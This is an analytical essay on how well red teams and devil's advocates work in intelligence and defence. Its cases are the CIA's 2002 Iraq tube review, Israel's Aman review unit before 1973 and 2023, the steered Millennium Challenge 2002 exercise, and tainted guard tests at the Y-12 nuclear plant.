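The CIA did ask for a second opinion. On 16 September 2002, four days after work on the estimate began, it gave intelligence on the tubes to a team of its own contractors. The next day they delivered a paper concluding that the tubes were consistent with centrifuge rotors and seemed inconsistent with rocket casings. The CIA used the paper in its extensive assessment of the tubes that month, and that assessment became the basis for the majority view in the estimate.

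The CIA supplied all the contractors' material, including the ground weapons centre's analysis. The contractors did not speak to that centre or consult the Energy Department about the data. "This was internal to the agency," one of them told the Senate Intelligence Committee. Energy Department analysts said the contractors had lacked data on the high pressures inside rocket motors, and had therefore misread Iraq's pressure tests as too severe for a rocket. The committee concluded that the exercise was not an attempt to challenge assumptions and called it an example of "collective rationalization".

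Tenet remembered a much better process. In a memoir passage reproduced by National Review, he says the CIA tested its theory by bringing in a "red team" of highly experienced experts from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, "people who had actually built centrifuges". They judged the tubes more suited to nuclear use than to anything else. These are very probably the same people as the contractors in the Senate report, whose name is blacked out in the published version but whose role and conclusion match Tenet's account.

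Tenet may well be right about their expertise. But people who have built centrifuges are best placed to say whether a tube could work in one, and all the agencies already agreed that these tubes could, if modified. The agencies disagreed about whether Iraq more likely wanted the tubes for centrifuges or for rockets, and settling that required someone who knew about rockets and had seen the Energy Department's case. The committee's judgment is therefore more convincing than Tenet's label. The review hardly met the tests of independence and access for a red team, since the theory's proponent chose all the evidence and the reviewers had only one day, which was too short to look for more. A second opinion obtained this way can easily serve to legitimize the original view, whatever the CIA intended.

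The CIA's laboratory tests had a similar weakness. The agency had the tubes spun to see whether they could survive as rotors, but did not invite the Energy Department to take part. A CIA analyst explained, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove". The first report, in January 2003, described five tests and said that one tube had run at 90,000 revolutions per minute for two hours. The CIA issued a corrected version in May, after the invasion was over, partly because Energy Department analysts had asked questions. There had been 31 tests, and the successful run had lasted 65 minutes. The Energy Department concluded that the tubes were too weak for a working centrifuge, which has to spin continuously for years.

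### Would a red team have changed the estimate?

A commissioned challenge probably would have corrected the error about the tubes. The government already had specific evidence that they were for rockets, and a team with a rocket engineer and access to both sides' papers could have found it in a few weeks. *Case Study* traces the mistaken nuclear judgment chiefly to the failure to work out why Iraq wanted the tubes. Correcting that failure would not necessarily have reversed the judgment, because the Energy Department rejected the centrifuge theory and still agreed, for other reasons, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Of the four agencies that analysed all the sources, only the State Department's bureau disagreed.

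A red team could also have checked those other reasons by tracing each claim to its source, as the Senate Intelligence Committee later did. The estimate said Iraq was expanding its nuclear laboratories, production facilities and procurement networks. The committee found that this claim rested on one report, about a new office building and a planned technical college. The claim that much of the chemical stockpile was new rested largely on a suspicion that Iraq had been moving chemical weapons in early 2002, and that suspicion was based largely on the presence of a particular type of tanker truck.

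The biological case would have been harder for a red team to check. Most of the detail about mobile weapons laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who turned out to be a fabricator. American intelligence had no direct access to him, and the CIA did not share some of the doubts about him with most analysts outside the agency. A State Department analyst said that without Curveball one could honestly say only that Iraq had a motive for such a programme and was trying to buy parts that would support it. A red team would have needed the CIA's restricted cables to discover how weak a source he was, and the agency was reluctant to share them even with cleared colleagues.

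The recorded dissents also suggest how far a challenge might have gone. The State Department's intelligence bureau, the most sceptical agency on the nuclear question, called the evidence inadequate to show a comprehensive effort to acquire nuclear weapons, but still believed that Saddam wanted them and was pursuing at least a limited effort. No agency seriously dissented from the estimate's biological judgments. A red team might have gone further than any agency did, but it would have had to argue that Iraq was obstructing inspectors while having almost nothing to hide, which was close to the truth but would have sounded far-fetched in 2002.

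The Silberman-Robb commission and Robert Jervis, a political scientist who wrote a book on intelligence failures, interpret this situation differently. *Case Study* accepts that suspecting Iraq was reasonable and that only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew about some of his decisions to give up weapons. It faults the agencies for letting a hypothesis become a presumption, and concludes that they should have been "less wrong" and more candid about what they did not know. Jervis is more pessimistic. He doubts that hard questions from policymakers would have led the agencies to revise their analysis substantially, according to *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a Hudson Institute review of his book. The review says the real failure was that the agencies presented their analysis with too much certainty.

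The two positions are compatible if the aim of a challenge is to lower confidence. With the evidence available in 2002, a good red team would probably have produced an estimate that Iraq might well have kept some chemical or biological weapons, that the agencies had little recent evidence, and that the tubes were more likely for rockets. That estimate would still have been partly wrong, but it would have given Congress a much better idea of how little the agencies knew. Whether it would have prevented the war is much more doubtful.

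A red team would have helped only if the agencies had listened to it, and their response to UN inspectors suggests they might not have. The inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 with better access than any red team in Washington could have had. They found no sign of biological weapons work at an institute that the estimate had named as a suspected production site. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) examined the rocket factory, interviewed an engineer and used documents to trace the tubes' unusual specifications to an order to improve the rocket without redesigning it. On 7 March 2003 the State Department circulated the text of the IAEA's conclusion that it had found no evidence of any use for the tubes other than in rockets. Many analysts attributed the inspectors' findings to inexperience and Iraqi deception, and the CIA issued reports rejecting the conclusion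 about the tubes. *Case Study* observes that analysts had built a theory that almost nothing could disprove, since they could always dismiss evidence for rockets as a cover story.

A red team inside the government would have had some advantages over the inspectors. It could have worked before the agencies had committed themselves in print, and nobody could have accused it of being fooled by Iraqi hosts. But it would have needed a sponsor who could make the CIA answer its findings, and the dissenters had none. Tenet complains in the memoir that the Energy Department's representative at the final meeting was not a technical expert and could not explain his department's view convincingly. That may be true, but the department had set out its case in an eight-page paper thirteen months earlier. In *Statement by Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet* (2003), almost five months after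 the invasion, Tenet still stood by the estimate's judgments and said that the agencies encouraged dissent. The agencies did print the dissent, but nobody was required to answer it. The unclassified public version said only that "some" specialists favoured the conventional-weapons explanation, without revealing that these included the government's nuclear experts.

Political pressure is another possible reason a challenge would have failed. The Senate committee and the presidential commission both found no evidence that it had shaped the analysis, although the commission relied heavily on the analysts' own assurances. In an exchange of letters with Powers, Jervis writes that he would have liked to blame President Bush and Vice President Cheney for the intelligence failure, as he does for the war, but that his research did not support it. He thinks blaming them lets the agencies off too easily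 and encourages false hopes about the accuracy of future estimates.

### The 2004 requirement for alternative analysis

The CIA announced changes as soon as the Senate report appeared. Its deputy director, John McLaughlin, said in the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned* that every estimate now went through a "devil's advocate" analysis before publication and that the agency was assembling an outside panel to challenge its assessments. He also expected key reports to contain more doubts and caveats. More caveats would have helped readers in 2002, but not necessarily the analysts. Kerr and colleagues found that many papers on Iraq carried proper caveats and that the growing need for them never led anyone to review the underlying assumptions.

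Congress put a similar requirement into law in December 2004, in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act. The act created a Director of National Intelligence, separate from the head of the CIA, and required the director to set up a process for alternative analysis, which it said was commonly called "red-team analysis". The director had to make a named person or office responsible for ensuring that the agencies carried out this analysis "as appropriate", and to report to Congress on progress.

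A standing duty of this kind directly addresses the 2002 failure, because someone has to consider a challenge even when everyone is confident. But the phrase "as appropriate" weakens the duty. In 2002 the managers who could have ordered a red team saw no need for one, and under the act an equally confident official could decide that an alternative analysis was not appropriate. McLaughlin's rule left less room for such discretion because it covered every estimate, though a critique required every time can become a formality.

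Three months after the act passed, the presidential WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) placed part of the duty on the people who read intelligence. It urged policymakers to accept no important assessment without asking sharp questions about how the agencies had reached it and "what alternatives might also be true". It denied that such questioning would politicise intelligence. The events of summer 2002 suggest a difficulty, since officials may ask sharp questions only about the conclusions they dislike.

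There is little public evidence of the act's effect. The agencies adopted rules about alternatives, including the 2015 rule that Gerber wants military planners to copy, but adopting rules does not show that analysts took the alternatives seriously or that estimates became more accurate. Most estimates remain classified, and outsiders seldom learn what was in a draft before a critic saw it.

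## Israel's devil's advocate unit: a permanent office for dissent

The American law of 2004 let officials decide when alternative analysis was appropriate. Israel had adopted a stricter arrangement about thirty years earlier, a permanent office inside military intelligence that argues against the official assessment whether or not anyone asks it to. William Colby proposed a similar mechanism for the American agencies after the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, but it was never put into effect. His proposal still helped inspire later mechanisms such as the Red Cell, created for the Director of Central Intelligence after the attacks of 11 September 2001, as Marchio recounts in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War*.

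### The surprise of 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate, known as Aman, had long held that Egypt would not go to war until it acquired the long-range strike aircraft needed to neutralise the Israeli air force. The theory came from good sources and was probably right at first. But in October 1972 President Anwar Sadat told his senior commanders that he would fight without waiting for more weapons.

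The political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph compares 1973 with 2023 in a Hebrew essay, *Between Two Failures*. He describes how the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, obtained the record of Sadat's meeting, and how Aman's director and the head of its Egyptian branch still kept to the old theory. In April 1973, sources warned of an attack in mid-May. Syria asked for a delay, no attack came, and Aman became even more confident. In October, Aman explained Egyptian preparations to cross the Suez Canal as an exercise.

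Israel's government set up a commission of inquiry on 18 November 1973, according to the Ministry of Defense's *Agranat Committee*. The commission found that the country's leaders had received no assessment except Aman's. According to The Jerusalem Post, one result of its report was Aman's Review Department, nicknamed *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely".

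Two other remedies accompanied the unit. The Mossad, the Foreign Ministry and the army's regional commands began writing their own assessments. Aman also told anyone who disagreed with its view to circulate a "different opinion" memo, because in 1973 superiors had ignored the warnings of a junior officer in Southern Command, Binyamin Siman-Tov.

### How the unit works

The fullest public description of the unit in English comes from Yosef Kuperwasser, whose work it criticised. He ran Aman's research division, which writes the national assessment, for five years until June 2006. In *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, Kuperwasser (2007) explains that the unit regularly criticises the analysts' products and writes papers arguing against them. It also writes about sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment considers unlikely.

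The unit sends its memos directly to the office of Aman's director and to all major decision makers, so the research division cannot soften or stop them. This is a much shorter reporting line than most red teams have. Its staff are very experienced officers whom the analysts respect. Any analyst may also write a "different opinion" memo, and Kuperwasser says senior officers do not criticise those who do, although few analysts use the option.

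These protections are largely customs, and they depend on the director. He is the closest thing the unit has to a sponsor, but he is also responsible for the assessment it attacks, so the unit has no protection from him. In September 2022 the director, Aharon Haliva, said publicly that Gaza would stay quiet for at least five years, so a year later the unit would have had to persuade him to abandon a position he had taken in public.

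### The warnings before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and abducting 251. In February 2025 the army gave journalists a summary of its inquiry. According to the passages Bar-Joseph quotes, Aman had judged that Hamas could be restrained and was neither interested in a wide war nor preparing for one. The army's inquiry and that of the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, also established that Israel had obtained versions of Hamas's attack plan in 2018 and 2022. Israeli intelligence called the plan "Jericho Wall", and the army never adopted it as a scenario to prepare for.

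Most of what is known about the unit's work in those weeks comes from its head. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a Channel 12 report on a letter the unnamed officer wrote on 3 December, after the attack. He said he had challenged the assumption that Hamas wanted quiet in notes on 21 and 26 September, which went to "all decision-makers in the military and the political echelon". He said he had also made the case at Aman's annual assessment session on 26 September and to its director the next day. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering.

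Kuperwasser is more doubtful, writing in a later Hebrew essay, *The Perfect Storm*, that nobody knows whether the unit published a different view of Hamas's intentions, and that if it did, it influenced no one. The officer probably did send the notes, since he gave exact dates and identified a large readership that could have contradicted him. It is less clear how much of a warning they contained. Their reported thesis was about Hamas's motives and timing, and a reader could have taken "confrontation" to mean another round of rocket fire, for which the army was much better prepared than for an invasion.

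About two weeks before the attack, the head of Southern Command, Yaron Finkelman, asked Aman to re-examine its assessment of Hamas. The devil's advocate unit existed to answer this kind of question. But according to published accounts that Kuperwasser cites, Aman gave the job to the head of the research division's own Palestinian desk, who found no reason to change the assessment. If those accounts and the unit head's dates are both right, Aman asked the people who wrote the assessment to check it during the same two weeks in which the unit was disputing it.

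The most specific dissent came from outside the devil's advocate unit. "V", as the press calls her, a non-commissioned officer in Aman's electronic eavesdropping unit, Unit 8200, emailed a warning that Hamas was preparing an attack. An officer dismissed it, according to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre. Kuperwasser adds that V sent her warnings to a small circle and did not use the "different opinion" procedure, which would have taken them to senior officers and required someone to respond. Nobody in Aman issued a "different opinion" memo on the eve of the attack.

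The unit's head had a wide distribution list but argued mainly from diplomacy, while very few people read V's evidence of Hamas's preparations. A note to the head's list that combined the diplomatic argument with V's evidence would have been much harder to dismiss. Hanauer and Connell conclude that the conflict would probably have been far more limited if decision makers had paid more attention to the warning intelligence. This is plausible because even a modest alert could have put more troops on the border, but it assumes that someone would have picked out the right warning before knowing the outcome.

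More people now say they dissented. In October 2026 Arutz 7's *Fleeing from Responsibility* published the defence of Lieutenant Colonel Arieh Amidror, the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, whom the army dismissed over the attack. He denies professional responsibility for the missing warning, presents more messages between himself and V, and says he too tried to challenge the accepted view. Israel National News's *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* (2026) describes the document as a series of objections to the army's decision to blame him personally. Amidror has an obvious interest in this version. Kuperwasser also has an interest, though a milder one, because he writes that he warned twice in the year before the war and was told that every professional considered Hamas deterred.

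An independent inquiry could compare these claims with the original messages, but Israel has not yet created one with the powers of a state commission. On 25 November 2026 parliament voted 65 to 50 to give initial approval to a bill for a five-member commission that would deliver an interim report within a year. The bill needs three more readings, according to the Straits Times's *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026).

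### Why readers discount a permanent dissenter

Kuperwasser says the unit lost influence over the years mainly because people realised that the opposing view it presented was not necessarily its own. Their reaction was reasonable, because readers learn almost nothing from an objection by an office that objects to nearly everything.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a minister thinks an assessment has a 5% chance of being wrong. If a critic objects to every wrong assessment and 90% of correct ones, then by Bayes' rule an objection should raise the minister's estimate only to about 5.5%. If a second critic objects to half of wrong assessments and 5% of correct ones, an objection should raise the estimate to about 34%, even though this critic misses half the errors.

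This applies only to the bare fact of an objection. New evidence in a memo should count equally whoever sends it, but only if someone reads the memo closely, and a busy minister may not do so when the sender's conclusion is predictable. The unit's worst-case papers make the problem worse because they deliberately cover unlikely events, so most will turn out wrong even if the work is excellent.

### Experiments on assigned and sincere dissent

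The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether an assigned dissenter has the same effect as a sincere one. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, compared a sincere minority with three versions of an assigned devil's advocate. The sincere minority stimulated more and better thinking than any of the three. In a companion experiment, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001), Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more support for their initial view. They may have felt that they had dealt with the opposing view just by hearing someone recite it.

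In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) used participants closer to real decision makers, putting 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups, all three members had privately preferred the same option beforehand, while in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate procedure. The researchers measured how much each group favoured information that supported its preferred option. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than the devil's advocate did.

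Assigned dissent can still be useful despite these results, because an organisation that removes its devil's advocate may be left with no dissent at all. *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) compared groups that used devil's advocacy with groups that sought consensus. The devil's advocacy groups made better recommendations and brought out better assumptions, but the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more eager to keep working together. Schwenk's 1990 review of the experiments, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, also found that devil's advocacy produced better results than relying on an expert's unchallenged recommendation.

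Structured techniques, which make analysts test their conclusions step by step, might avoid the problem of sincerity. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists the possible explanations, marks which evidence is inconsistent with each, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) tested this on professionals, half of whom had experience in intelligence. The technique significantly reduced bias only among those without that experience. *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or not. Those told to use it did not follow all the steps, the evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate.

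Kuperwasser writes that Aman's analysts used this technique sporadically and ruled out a broad ground attack from Gaza despite plenty of information pointing to one. He also says they did not use a red team that tried to think like Hamas.

The experiments apply only partly to a permanent unit. Participants typically spend a short time together on a problem that has no consequences for their careers. A unit that has existed for decades has a reputation, so listeners could discount its objections more after many false alarms or less after a few good calls. Its officers may also believe what they write, as the unit's head says he did in September 2023. Sincere dissent is far riskier in an army than in a laboratory, and real dissenters' better performance is of little use if they keep quiet. The finding most likely to hold in practice is that dissenters have more influence when listeners know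 their objections are sincere.

### The case for a permanent unit

A permanent unit can challenge an assumption without being commissioned to do so. If its head's account is accurate, the Israeli unit disputed the central assumption about Hamas four times in one week without waiting for an order. Its challenges changed nothing, but the ability to make them was an advantage over the American arrangement in 2002, when nobody in Washington commissioned a challenge because nobody thought one was necessary.

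The advantage is greatest when natural dissenters are scarce. Bar-Joseph, quoted by Milshtein (2026) in *50 years and one day*, says that many people inside military intelligence warned of war in 1973 but the director ignored them. In 2023, he says, most of the directorate was wrong. Having several agencies did not solve this. Kuperwasser counts at least five bodies with some responsibility for warning of an attack from Gaza. All of them failed, partly because they used similar information and methods.

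A permanent unit can also preserve skills that the rest of the organisation is losing. Guterman, Siman-Tov and Eiran's *How Did Warning of War Disappear from Israel's Security Concept?*, another Hebrew essay, traces how warning gradually ceased to be Aman's organising purpose. Kuperwasser reports that warning had been central to intelligence officers' training about a decade earlier but was later neglected. The unit survived this change but lost influence during it, so retaining specialists did not ensure that others listened to them. Staff who stay for years may also grow close to the people they criticise, a familiar problem among inspectors.

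Some of these weaknesses look fixable. The unit could mark which of its objections it believes and how strongly, so that readers could tell a warning from an exercise. Aman could send it every request to re-examine an assessment, such as Finkelman's, and give it the raw reports from people like V. The research division could be required to answer the unit's objections in writing, as Gerber proposes for American war planners. These changes would not have guaranteed a correct warning in 2023, but having to answer in writing would at least have forced the Palestinian desk to explain why it thought the unit was wrong.

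## Millennium Challenge 2002: an exercise steered to a result

Israel's devil's advocates could write freely, but their readers could ignore them. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military experiment, the red team fought in a simulated war, so it could demonstrate a weakness as well as describe one. But the organizers controlled the rules and scoring, so they could change results that were not useful to them.

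US Joint Forces Command, which developed new ways for the armed services to fight together, ran the experiment from 24 July to 15 August 2002 on the orders of Congress. *Millennium Challenge 2002* (Myers, 2002), an article by one of the command's analysts, reports that the experiment cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people at 25 locations. Some of the forces were real, and the rest were simulated by a network of 42 computer models.

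The scenario was set in 2007. An American force called Blue faced a rogue commander who held more than half of an unstable Middle Eastern country called Red. The command wanted to know whether Blue could carry out "rapid decisive operations", which meant winning in weeks a conflict that would once have taken months. Its hypothesis combined three newer ideas:

- A standing joint headquarters would have a core staff who already worked together before a crisis.
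- An "operational net assessment" would pool intelligence on the enemy's politics, economy and armed forces, and predict how he would react to each American move.
- "Effects-based operations" would aim at the enemy's will and ability to resist, using diplomacy and economic pressure as well as weapons.

With all three, according to Myers, the command expected a 2007 force to succeed against "a determined 2007 enemy".

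The command was testing its own ideas. In the Pentagon transcript *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), Major General Dean Cash told reporters that his directorate had both developed the concepts and designed the experiment. The command's analysis plan defined success as the "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the main concept, and did not include rejecting it. General William Kernan, who led the command, said beforehand that he expected most of the things being tested to work and some to fail, according to DVIDS's military news report *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*.

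Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine lieutenant general who commanded the opposing force, already distrusted the process. In Zenko's account for War on the Rocks, the command had told Congress that a 2001 exercise corroborated effects-based operations. Van Riper complained that this was untrue and was promised that the next event would be "a free play and honest exercise". On the eve of Millennium Challenge, Kernan said publicly that the opposing force could win.

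### The strike on the fleet

Van Riper set out his version in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, dated 12 August 2002, three days before the event ended. He knew Blue could intercept electronic communications, so he sent his most sensitive orders by courier, and his airfields used flashing lights instead of radio calls to launch planes. He also gave subordinates broad instructions so they could act without contacting him.

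Blue issued an ultimatum that expired on the morning of 27 July. Van Riper tried twice to open talks but failed. On 26 July he rehearsed an air attack over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use, and saw no reaction. When a second group of American amphibious ships moved through the straits the next morning, he concluded that Blue would attack no matter what he did, and he struck first with ships, aircraft and missiles.

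A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare assessed the damage. His list of lost ships included major warships and four amphibious ships. Popular accounts usually put the total at sixteen. The controllers allowed only four losses, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper writes that the controllers worked backwards from what Blue needed to continue.

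In the popular version, the controllers stopped the game, refloated the fleet and started again. Kernan later confirmed that the fleet had been sunk and did not dispute the refloating. Van Riper describes the refloating as a scoring decision rather than a restart, but either way Blue got back most of the ships it had lost.

Some retellings also exaggerate the role of primitive weapons. The National Security Archive (2024) describes an enemy that defeated a battle group in ten minutes by attacking from commercial ships and using other unconventional means. But according to Van Riper's report, the small boats, fishing fleet and captured freighters "had minimal effects", and the controllers had refused his earlier plan to fire missiles from merchant ships. The couriers and signal lights helped hide his preparations, but the attack was largely conventional.

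### How the controllers took over

The controllers limited the opposing force before the strike as well as after it, usually for a practical reason. Van Riper rated how much each limit would impair an assessment of the concepts. These were some of the main ones:

| Limit on the opposing force | Controllers' reason | Van Riper's rating |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks on American forces deploying in the 17 days before play began | Blue could not adjust its orders during that time | Moderate |
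| No major attacks at night unless Blue acted first | Too few staff to run the event around the clock | Significant |
| No shooting down of a chartered transport aircraft on 27 July | The computer running Blue's deployment could not stop | Moderate to significant |
| No chemical weapons | Out of character for the enemy commander; later, too secret for the exercise | Significant |
| Exercise director gives orders to Van Riper's staff from 29 July | Blue had not created the conditions for its landings | Very significant |
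| Forces on two of four defended islands surrender on 5 August | Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four | Moderate by itself |

His harsher ratings are more believable because he rated other problems as minor, including simulated news coverage that favoured Blue. Blue also benefited from generous assumptions about its equipment, firing 67 more anti-missile interceptors than the Navy would have had in 2007, even if the first deliveries had come a year early.

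The decisive change came on 29 July, when the exercise director began sending instructions directly to the officer playing Van Riper's chief of staff. Real troops were due to land on a fixed schedule, but in the simulation Red's air defences still blocked the landing. Messages reproduced in Van Riper's report specify which radars Red should switch on so that Blue could find and destroy them. If that did not work, the controllers would turn the defences off themselves.

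Van Riper writes that from then on, the exercise director and Blue's senior mentor set the main conditions on the battlefield. On 3 August, the mentor took control of where Red kept its chemical weapons.

The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) relayed reports that Van Riper had withdrawn from command in protest. Van Riper himself said the director had taken over from him. Both accounts may be true, since he could have given up command after it had lost all its power.

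The later fighting followed a script. Blue's surveillance could not find the enemy commander in the simulation, so from 5 August the controllers scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August.

Scripting also made it hard to tell what the new concepts had achieved. At a review on 1 August, Blue's commander said a planned special forces raid showed that the net assessment could make a large force unnecessary. According to Van Riper, a control cell had given Blue's staff the information for the raid, and the controllers later worked backwards to connect it to the assessment's database. In September Cash told reporters that the net assessment had led a commander to target a few individuals instead of using a much larger force. This may well have been the same operation. Van Riper could not see Blue's information during play and may have missed other evidence, but if he is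 right, the net assessment got credit for a raid that Blue planned with information from the controllers.

### The organisers' defence

Kernan answered these criticisms at the Pentagon briefing on 17 September. He said he had large transport aircraft for only 36 hours because the services needed them for operations in Afghanistan and at home. In a real war, Blue would have waited for chemical contamination to clear or landed somewhere else, but the schedule and available training areas ruled out both. He also did not want to waste the troops' training time. General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, similarly defended reviving the fleet, arguing that a force killed on the first day would have sat idle for the next 13.

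Kernan thought the strike was partly an artefact of the exercise's setup. Peacetime shipping lanes forced the real ships close to shore, and the software moved the simulated fleet to the same positions, although the Navy would normally have fought from over the horizon. The ships' simulated defences had also been firing at commercial traffic, so the organisers switched some of the defences off. Kernan denied that anyone had decided the result in advance, and said Van Riper had seen the event only from his own side.

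The argument about time and safety is convincing for the landings, but it does not explain why the simulated war had to follow the same timetable. The U.S. Naval Institute described Millennium Challenge as largely a command-post exercise, in which headquarters staff do most of the work. Kernan himself said he would prefer to test many such concepts in simulation, where organisers can stop, reset and try again.

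His argument about the fleet has some merit, but the available check gives it only limited support. The naval officer who judged the strike later learned that Blue's missiles could not shoot down air-launched missiles in the model. When he removed every hit by air-launched missiles, only one more ship survived, the cruiser *Antietam*. This does not show what would have happened with the fleet farther out and its other defences working, which a rerun of the battle with those changes could have shown.

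Whatever the exact losses, the strike revealed a weakness in net assessment, one of the exercise's concepts, which was supposed to let the Americans "see all, know all". Cash said the controllers knew the strike was coming and wondered why Blue's staff did not. Blue's commander had sensed the danger, apparently through discussions with other commanders, but the net assessment had "obviously" failed. This was one of the most useful findings the organisers reported, and it came while Van Riper was still making his own decisions.

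### An experiment or a demonstration

In 2003 the Defense Science Board judged the event "more demonstration than experiment" because the organisers had orchestrated it in a way that ruled out free play. An idea can fail in an experiment because the result depends on whether it works, whereas the organisers of a demonstration arrange the conditions so that an audience can see the idea working. Both can be useful, but only an experiment provides much evidence that the idea would survive an enemy's resistance.

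The Board cited Van Riper's concerns, so its judgment is not fully independent of his. But U.S. Joint Forces Command's own *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* acknowledges that the command constrained the opposing force until "the end state was scripted", and that the script ensured a Blue victory. The same report calls the event the most extensive and realistic assessment of the command's concepts to date.

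A scripted exercise can still test some things. Kernan said the organisers forced Blue into a risky raid to see how quickly its commanders could plan one, and for that purpose it mattered little whether the raid succeeded. Who won the war also didn't affect the results for a new communications system, which let Blue's commander work with more than 400 planners and commanders from an aircraft, with only about 15 minutes out of contact.

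From 29 July at the latest, however, the event could not test its main hypothesis, because nobody can learn whether a force would defeat a determined enemy if the enemy has to let it win. Myers reports that most participants still judged the event a success in determining whether the military could conduct rapid decisive operations within the decade.

Kernan said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward, and that effects-based operations and the net assessment needed more work. This counts against the cruder claim that the organisers rigged the event to pass every idea. But he also predicted that effects-based operations would become the nation's future doctrine. Failure in the experiment could delay the concept but seems to have had little chance of ending it.

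The underlying fault was that one event served as a test of new concepts, a training exercise and a public demonstration. When these purposes conflicted, the training could not wait, because the aircraft would leave after 36 hours regardless of how far the simulated war had progressed. The test was easier to give up, particularly for a sponsor that wanted its concepts to succeed. There was also financial pressure. Cash recalled political leaders saying that the outcome of such experiments would affect budgets. The command's representatives later told the Defense Science Board that red teams should start earlier, before large sums, and therefore egos and careers, depend on a concept.

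### Rules that would have kept the result informative

The Board had understood that the organisers would allow the opposing force some free play and document when and why they constrained it. Both commitments were sound but needed firmer rules.

The most useful rule would have separated the test from the training. The controllers could have let the simulated war run to its end, recorded the result, and then started a new run with the fleet restored and the landings on schedule. Restoring the fleet would have done no harm as long as the first result still counted. If there were not enough staff or computers for two runs, the organisers could have held a smaller, simulation-only event.

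They also needed to fix the limits before play started. Instead, they changed the rules for night fighting twice in the first days, and one version let Blue start combat on land but forbade Red to do so. Some changes are unavoidable in an event this large, but someone outside the command should have had to approve them. According to the Defense Science Board, an independent red team from the Secretary of Defense's office assessed the event, but that role did not in itself give the team a say over the rules.

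For each intervention, the record should show what the models produced, what the controllers substituted, who decided and why. The ban on chemical weapons shows why such a record is needed. On 29 July the controllers told Van Riper that using them did not fit the enemy commander's character, although he thought the character's official profile clearly allowed it. On 1 August they said the American response would be too secret for the exercise. In September Kernan emphasised the aircraft schedule. All three reasons may have been genuine, but only a record made at the time could show which one led to the ban.

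A record helps only if it limits what the sponsor can conclude. Once the controllers had overruled the opposing force, no result that depended on their decision should have counted as evidence that the concepts could defeat an enemy. A table in Van Riper's report is a simple model for such a record. It lists the naval officer's judgment of each ship beside the controllers' ruling.

Finally, the command could have published the red team's account alongside its own. Kernan said in 2002 that much of Van Riper's report would probably be releasable. The Pentagon released part of it only in 2024, eleven years after a researcher at the National Security Archive requested it. By then Joint Forces Command no longer existed. Anderson and Dilegge (2015) write in *Six Rules for Wargaming* that the command's credibility never recovered from Millennium Challenge, but Anderson served on the red team and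 is not a neutral judge.

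## Guard tests at US nuclear sites: defenders who knew the attack

In Millennium Challenge, the controllers restricted the red team openly enough for its commander to write a report about it. Defenders can spoil a test less visibly by learning the attackers' plans beforehand. The result then looks like a real success, and the people who rely on it may never find out that it isn't. In 2003, the federal manager of a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee detected such a result, but only because his guards had done better than forecast.

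### How force-on-force exercises work

In a force-on-force exercise, mock attackers try to reach a target inside a guarded site and the site's guards try to stop them. The target may be a store of enriched uranium or the equipment that cools a reactor. The weapons fire blanks and laser beams, and sensors on each participant register a fatal hit. Controllers enforce the safety rules and settle disputes about who counts as dead. At commercial reactors, a separate set of guards protects the site and does not take part in the exercise.

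The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge makes weapons components and stores enriched uranium. The Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the plant, uses live tests to judge whether guards can protect a site, identify the training they need and confirm that improvements work. Each live test at Y-12 cost between $50,000 and $85,000, according to *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), a report by the department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General. To save money, planners simulated attacks on a computer and used live tests to check a selection of the simulations.

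### The Y-12 test of June 2003

On 26 June 2003 the guards at Y-12 faced four mock attacks in a test meant to provide realistic data for the site's security plan. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two, but they won all four. The site manager suspected that someone had compromised the test, began an inquiry and then asked the Inspector General for help.

The inspectors found that two of the participating guards had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected what they did or told others to do. But when the inspectors watched the simulations, they saw that certain events would reveal which attack was starting. The order of the targets was also supposed to be secret, but word of the remaining order spread among the lower ranks after the first attack. The DOE Office of Inspector General called the results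 "tainted" and advised against relying on them.

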